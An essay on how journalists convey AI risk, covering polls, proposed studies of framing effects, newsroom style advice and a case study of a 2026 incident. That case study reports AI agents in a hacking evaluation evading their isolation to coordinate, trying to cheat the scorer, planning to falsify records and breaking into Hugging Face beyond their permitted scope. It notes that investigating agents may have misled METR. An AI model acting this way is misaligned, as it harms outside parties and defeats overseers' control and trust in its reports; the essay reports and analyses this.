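| Politico (Landymore) | September | Is there at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | About two thirds |
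| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | Are you very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos (商傳媒) | Early October | Do you worry that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future? | 62% |

(The questions are paraphrases.)

The first two rows don't show that fear of extinction more than doubled over the summer, because the two polls offered different answers. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent could deny in June that extinction was likely and call the chance "moderate" in September without having changed his mind. The first poll also questioned registered voters, while the second questioned adults in general. Landymore's headline implies that people are terrified, but a person can see a moderate chance of disaster without being terrified.

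Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" was 44 percent in April 2025, 55 percent in March 2026 and 53 percent in September. The large increase came before the September warnings, and the share had barely changed in the poll taken after them.

This is evidence that people did not suddenly turn against AI in general in September, but it is not evidence against an effect on fear of extinction. Someone could become convinced that AI may destroy humanity in ten years and still expect it to be useful at work in the meantime.

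Other polls found widespread worry before September. In June, 52 percent of Americans told Pew that AI's growing role in everyday life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021, according to *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026). In Chapman University's annual survey of fears, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Although Chapman published the results on October 20, after the September coverage, it had collected the data in the spring, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026).

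Even a sharp rise in fear during September would have had several possible causes:

- **Events.** The July cyberattack and the executives' warnings could have worried people however reporters described them. Coverage is how most people learn of such events, so its existence can matter a great deal even if its tone matters little.
- **Jobs.** Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent in Quinnipiac's polls. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, well above the 62 percent who worried about losing control of it.
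- **Personal use.** The share who had used AI to research a subject rose from 37 to 51 percent over the same eleven months. A person who has caught a chatbot making things up may need no newspaper to become suspicious of it.

Using AI could make people either more or less wary of it. Tangermann concludes from the Pew figures that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it. But Chapman found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, and a Gallup survey of 37 countries found a similar pattern. The United States was one of only three countries where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup says it is unknown which causes which. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already trust it may use it more.

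The Quinnipiac polls do resemble the experiments in one respect: perceived harm changed more than support for regulation. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of respondents who thought AI would do more harm than good rose by 11 points, while the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose by 5, from 69 to 74 percent. Support for regulation was already high, so it had less room to grow.

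### Designs that could separate the causes

Researchers could question a panel before and after an event like the September warnings, and record what its members watched instead of relying on their memories. They could then compare viewers of newscasts that led with doomsday language with viewers of newscasts that covered the same event calmly. But the comparison works only if the two groups' views would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if one group also listens more to Trump.

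Random encouragement avoids that problem. Researchers could pay half of a panel, chosen at random, to watch a particular newscast for a month. Suppose that 50 percent of the paid group watches it, compared with 20 percent of the others, and that the paid group ends up 1.5 points more worried on a 100-point scale. The payment changed the viewing of only 30 percent of the group, so the estimated effect on those people is

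1.5 / (0.50 − 0.20) = 5 points.

This assumes that the payment changed people's opinions only by getting them to watch. It also measures the effect of the whole newscast compared with what they would have watched instead, so it can't isolate the effect of fearful wording.

A news app could isolate the effect of tone by randomly assigning volunteers to receive either fearful or calm versions of the same real stories for two months. Events, job worries and personal use of AI would then affect both groups equally on average. The volunteers could still skip stories, watch television and hear politicians reply, so the result would reflect their choices about what to read and the competing messages they heard, as well as the build-up of repeated exposure. Researchers could survey the volunteers again a month after the app stopped varying its stories to measure how much of any effect had faded.

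Such an experiment would still miss effects that spread from person to person. A volunteer who received only calm stories might hear the fearful version from a neighbor, which would make the two groups more alike and the effect of tone look smaller than it is. Researchers could reduce this problem by working with local newspapers to assign each town one version, but they would need many towns to detect effects as small as those in the experiments so far.

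## How can reporters convey risk without distorting it?

An article can frighten people without misleading them. If a dam is about to fail, the residents below should be afraid, and a report that leaves them calm has misled them. Emotional coverage misleads when the feeling it evokes is too strong or too weak for the evidence, or is about the wrong thing. The fearful article about the server makes readers dread "the next escape", but its only evidence is one test in which a model used a password that nobody had restricted. The fear would be much better justified if engineers had told the model to stay on the first server and it had left in nine out of ten tests.

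Calm words can mislead too. In 2026, the Associated Press (AP) began advising writers to replace "accident" with words such as "crash" when possible, because "accident" can imply that nobody was negligent. ACES's *AP announces stylebook changes; “healthcare” tops list* (2026) quotes the stylebook's editor, Anna Jo Bratton, as saying, "It's important to be honest, not just technically accurate." A phrase such as "unexpected model behavior" could similarly hide an AI company's negligence.

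The standard is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe because experts disagree widely about how likely one is. Reporters can still describe that disagreement and separate how bad an outcome would be from how likely it is. An article may reasonably make readers dread a loss of human control, as long as it doesn't present a possibility as a forecast.

Most experiments so far have measured how much a text changed readers' opinions, which doesn't show whether it misled them. To find that out, researchers would have to ask readers factual questions about the event and count the mistakes.

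### Tests of ways to explain AI

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports tests of several dozen ways to explain AI to the public. The institute, an American nonprofit that advises advocates on their messages, collected the data between 2022 and 2024.

It began with a pilot survey of 250 people, which the FrameWorks Institute describes in a methods supplement. Participants answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions chosen at random, and answered the questions again. The institute judged two definitions the most effective, and reports that they reduced people's focus on AI as sentient or conscious:

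- AI is a computer process for "identifying patterns in large amounts of data".
- AI can process data and find patterns, but "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do".

This evidence is weak. Every participant read a definition, so there was no control group, and someone who has just read that AI isn't conscious may simply repeat it. Only 21 percent of participants, about 52 people, said their understanding had changed, and only they described how. That is roughly ten people for each definition.

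The institute's main evidence comes from survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, though it also held 100 short interviews and six focus groups. In three waves, researchers randomly assigned the adults to read one of 32 short messages or nothing, with about 225 people in each group. Two messages about the people who build and use AI reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4 and 6.2 percent relative to the control group, but only one of these changes was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A message that compared AI to an echo of society's biases did little by itself. A version adding that AI echoes the interests of powerful people increased the belief that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent.

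With 32 messages and at least five sets of questions, the researchers could make about 160 comparisons, and the supplement describes no correction for multiple tests.

The experiments also measured support for policies such as independent audits of training data and a new federal commission to regulate AI. However, the published graphs show only changes in beliefs, so the institute has published no experimental evidence that any of its frames changed support for these policies. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute's advice to advocates, claims that describing AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation, but gives no figures. Some interview participants suggested regulation after reading about power, but one of the messages had just urged them to "hold corporations accountable".

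The FrameWorks Institute openly aims to help "progressive movements" win support for AI governance and to push "existential fears" into the background. Focus-group participants who thought AI might take over seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious, and the institute counts this as a success. By the standard of fit, that reassurance could be a mistake, because a system doesn't need consciousness to do damage. The institute itself also warns that people who hear that AI isn't conscious may conclude that it is objective and makes no errors.

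### Advice for newsrooms

In August 2023, the AP added guidance on AI to its stylebook, which many newsrooms follow. According to Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, the AP tells reporters to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI, to remember that people with their own aims built it, to check companies' claims about its power, and not to write only about far-off futures. The AP explains the first rule in the stylebook's entry on artificial intelligence, saying that these systems have no thoughts or feelings but can give the impression that they do.

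Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, give examples of what to avoid. CNN illustrated a story about software that finds patterns in financial data with a picture of a humanoid robot. Bloomberg reported that a crime-prediction algorithm had "90% accuracy" without explaining what the number meant. Kapoor and Narayanan also object to calling AI an inscrutable "black box" because the phrase lets developers avoid responsibility for their design choices. They compiled the list by analyzing more than 50 articles, as they explain in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. They did not test how the pitfalls affect readers.

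Some of this advice has support from experiments and some rests on argument alone:

| Advice | Given by | Evidence about readers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid humanizing words | AP, Kapoor and Narayanan | Tested: with the facts unchanged, the words made little or no difference to opinions of AI |
| Explain that AI isn't conscious | FrameWorks Institute | Weakly tested: people focused less on sentience |
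| Show the people who build and use AI | AP, FrameWorks Institute | Tested: slightly less belief that AI doesn't need humans |
| Don't illustrate AI with robots | Kapoor and Narayanan | Partly tested: film robots made no difference on average in the 2020 experiment |
| Don't write only about far-off futures | AP | Partly tested: extinction headlines did not clearly reduce concern about present harms |
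| Check company claims, explain accuracy figures and state limitations prominently | AP, Kapoor and Narayanan | No test found; rests on argument |

Advice to reporters can be sound even if no one has tested it on readers. For example, reporters should check a company's accuracy figure because it may be wrong, whatever the effect on readers' opinions.

Some of the advice is also out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan published their list two months before ChatGPT appeared, and the first pitfall on it is describing AI systems as acting independently of human supervision, or implying that they soon may. In 2022 that was usually an error. Roush (2026) reports in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* that by May 2026 the AP had a new entry for "AI agent", a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. A reporter who follows the old rule too strictly could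 now get the facts wrong.

### One incident, three opening sentences

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. The evaluation group METR investigated the agents' behavior and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they were looking for ways to fool the scoring program. OpenAI had paused some evaluations after earlier activity by its agents led to a security investigation. It approved a restart on July 7, four days before most of the agents joined the attack.

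A reporter could begin in at least three ways:

- Alarmed: "Hundreds of AI agents went rogue in July and attacked another company, in a preview of assaults that nobody may be able to stop."
- Awed: "Shut away from one another, some 1,200 artificial minds made contact in July, formed a society and began taking risks for the common good."
- Operational: "About 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a security test that OpenAI had restarted after an earlier problem, investigators found."

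The real coverage was similar. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used the alarmed version, though it quotes OpenAI's chief executive calling the event "a significant security incident". Newport, in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue*, quotes The Wall Street Journal calling it "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares". Ann Dooms, a professor in Brussels, describes an example of the awed version, a viral account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel of three successive "AI civilisations". Axios used an operational headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

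"Went rogue" suggests that the agents turned against their makers. METR found that they had a narrower aim, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In the reasoning METR saw, agents that planned to falsify their own records were always trying to trick the automated scorer, not people.

The awed opening presents the same behavior as altruism and leaves out the victim. METR did find agents risking their own scores on experiments so that others could learn from the results. But other agents had often recruited them because they had little left to lose, and the "common good" they served was cheating on a test. The word "society" is also an overstatement, since about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model.

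The operational opening has the opposite fault. It gives the agents no aim, so a reader could think that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. In fact, the instructions limited each agent to one specified approach to its task, and agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

**Company responsibility.** The first two openings don't mention OpenAI. Ahmed (2026) argues in *‘Going rogue’* that such language is convenient for AI companies, and quotes researcher Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering". Olson (2026) similarly complains in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that Patel's account distracts from human failures at OpenAI. Brookings and EPIC make the same complaint about humanizing language in general. Lawfare calls OpenAI's response criti-hype but does not suggest that the company planned the attack.

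In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" the attack. METR's findings give her some support, since OpenAI had deliberately turned off certain safety filters for the test, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards as a whole, so its findings don't establish that prevention would have been perfect. The operational opening is also slanted, because mentioning the restart encourages readers to conclude that the restart was careless, which METR did not investigate either.

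Only the operational opening gives a source, and its phrase "investigators found" still makes the evidence sound more certain than it is. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The records were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled its team.

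Early accounts of the incident also changed. In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the models had broken in to steal the answers to their test, but a month later METR concluded that this was not the main motive. Neutral wording did not make the early facts more reliable, since the calm Axios headline blamed one model and METR found that two were involved.

A better opening would combine parts of these versions:

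"In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Agents' written reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was outside their assignment, according to METR, an outside group. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards."

This is still alarming, and it should be. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". The evidence justifies fear that a company can lose control of its agents for days. It does not justify "assaults that nobody may be able to stop", because Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. (Many had already stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine.)

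### The costs of plain wording

A careful opening may attract fewer readers, but no experiment found so far tests this for AI news. The closest evidence comes from Britain, where exaggerated press releases about health research got little or no extra coverage. That coverage depended on reporters' choices, though, and readers might choose differently.

If plain wording does lose readers, editors face a trade-off. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an alarmed headline attracts 10,000 readers, and 30 percent of them come away with the false belief that the agents are still at large. A plain headline attracts 6,000, and 10 percent of them make the same mistake. The plain headline misleads 2,400 fewer people but correctly informs 1,600 fewer. A newspaper could measure the real numbers by randomly varying its headlines and asking some readers what they learned.

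Plain wording can also understate what a system does. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that people who object to words such as "intent" often do so to avoid discussing the danger. He thinks AI companies are responsible for their models and do not fully control them. METR's findings support both claims. By contrast, Ahmed quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that Anthropic's agents in one incident were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". A reporter who said the same of the Hugging Face attack would be wrong. The FrameWorks Institute's definition of AI as a process for finding patterns in data would also leave a reader unable to see how such an attack could happen.

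Under Dennett's intentional stance, reporters can use verbs such as "tried", "searched" and "coordinated", which describe behavior METR documented, but not words for feelings. When one agent discovered the others' messages, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A reporter can quote that sentence and attribute it to the agent. Writing "The agent was thrilled" would claim a feeling the investigation did not establish.
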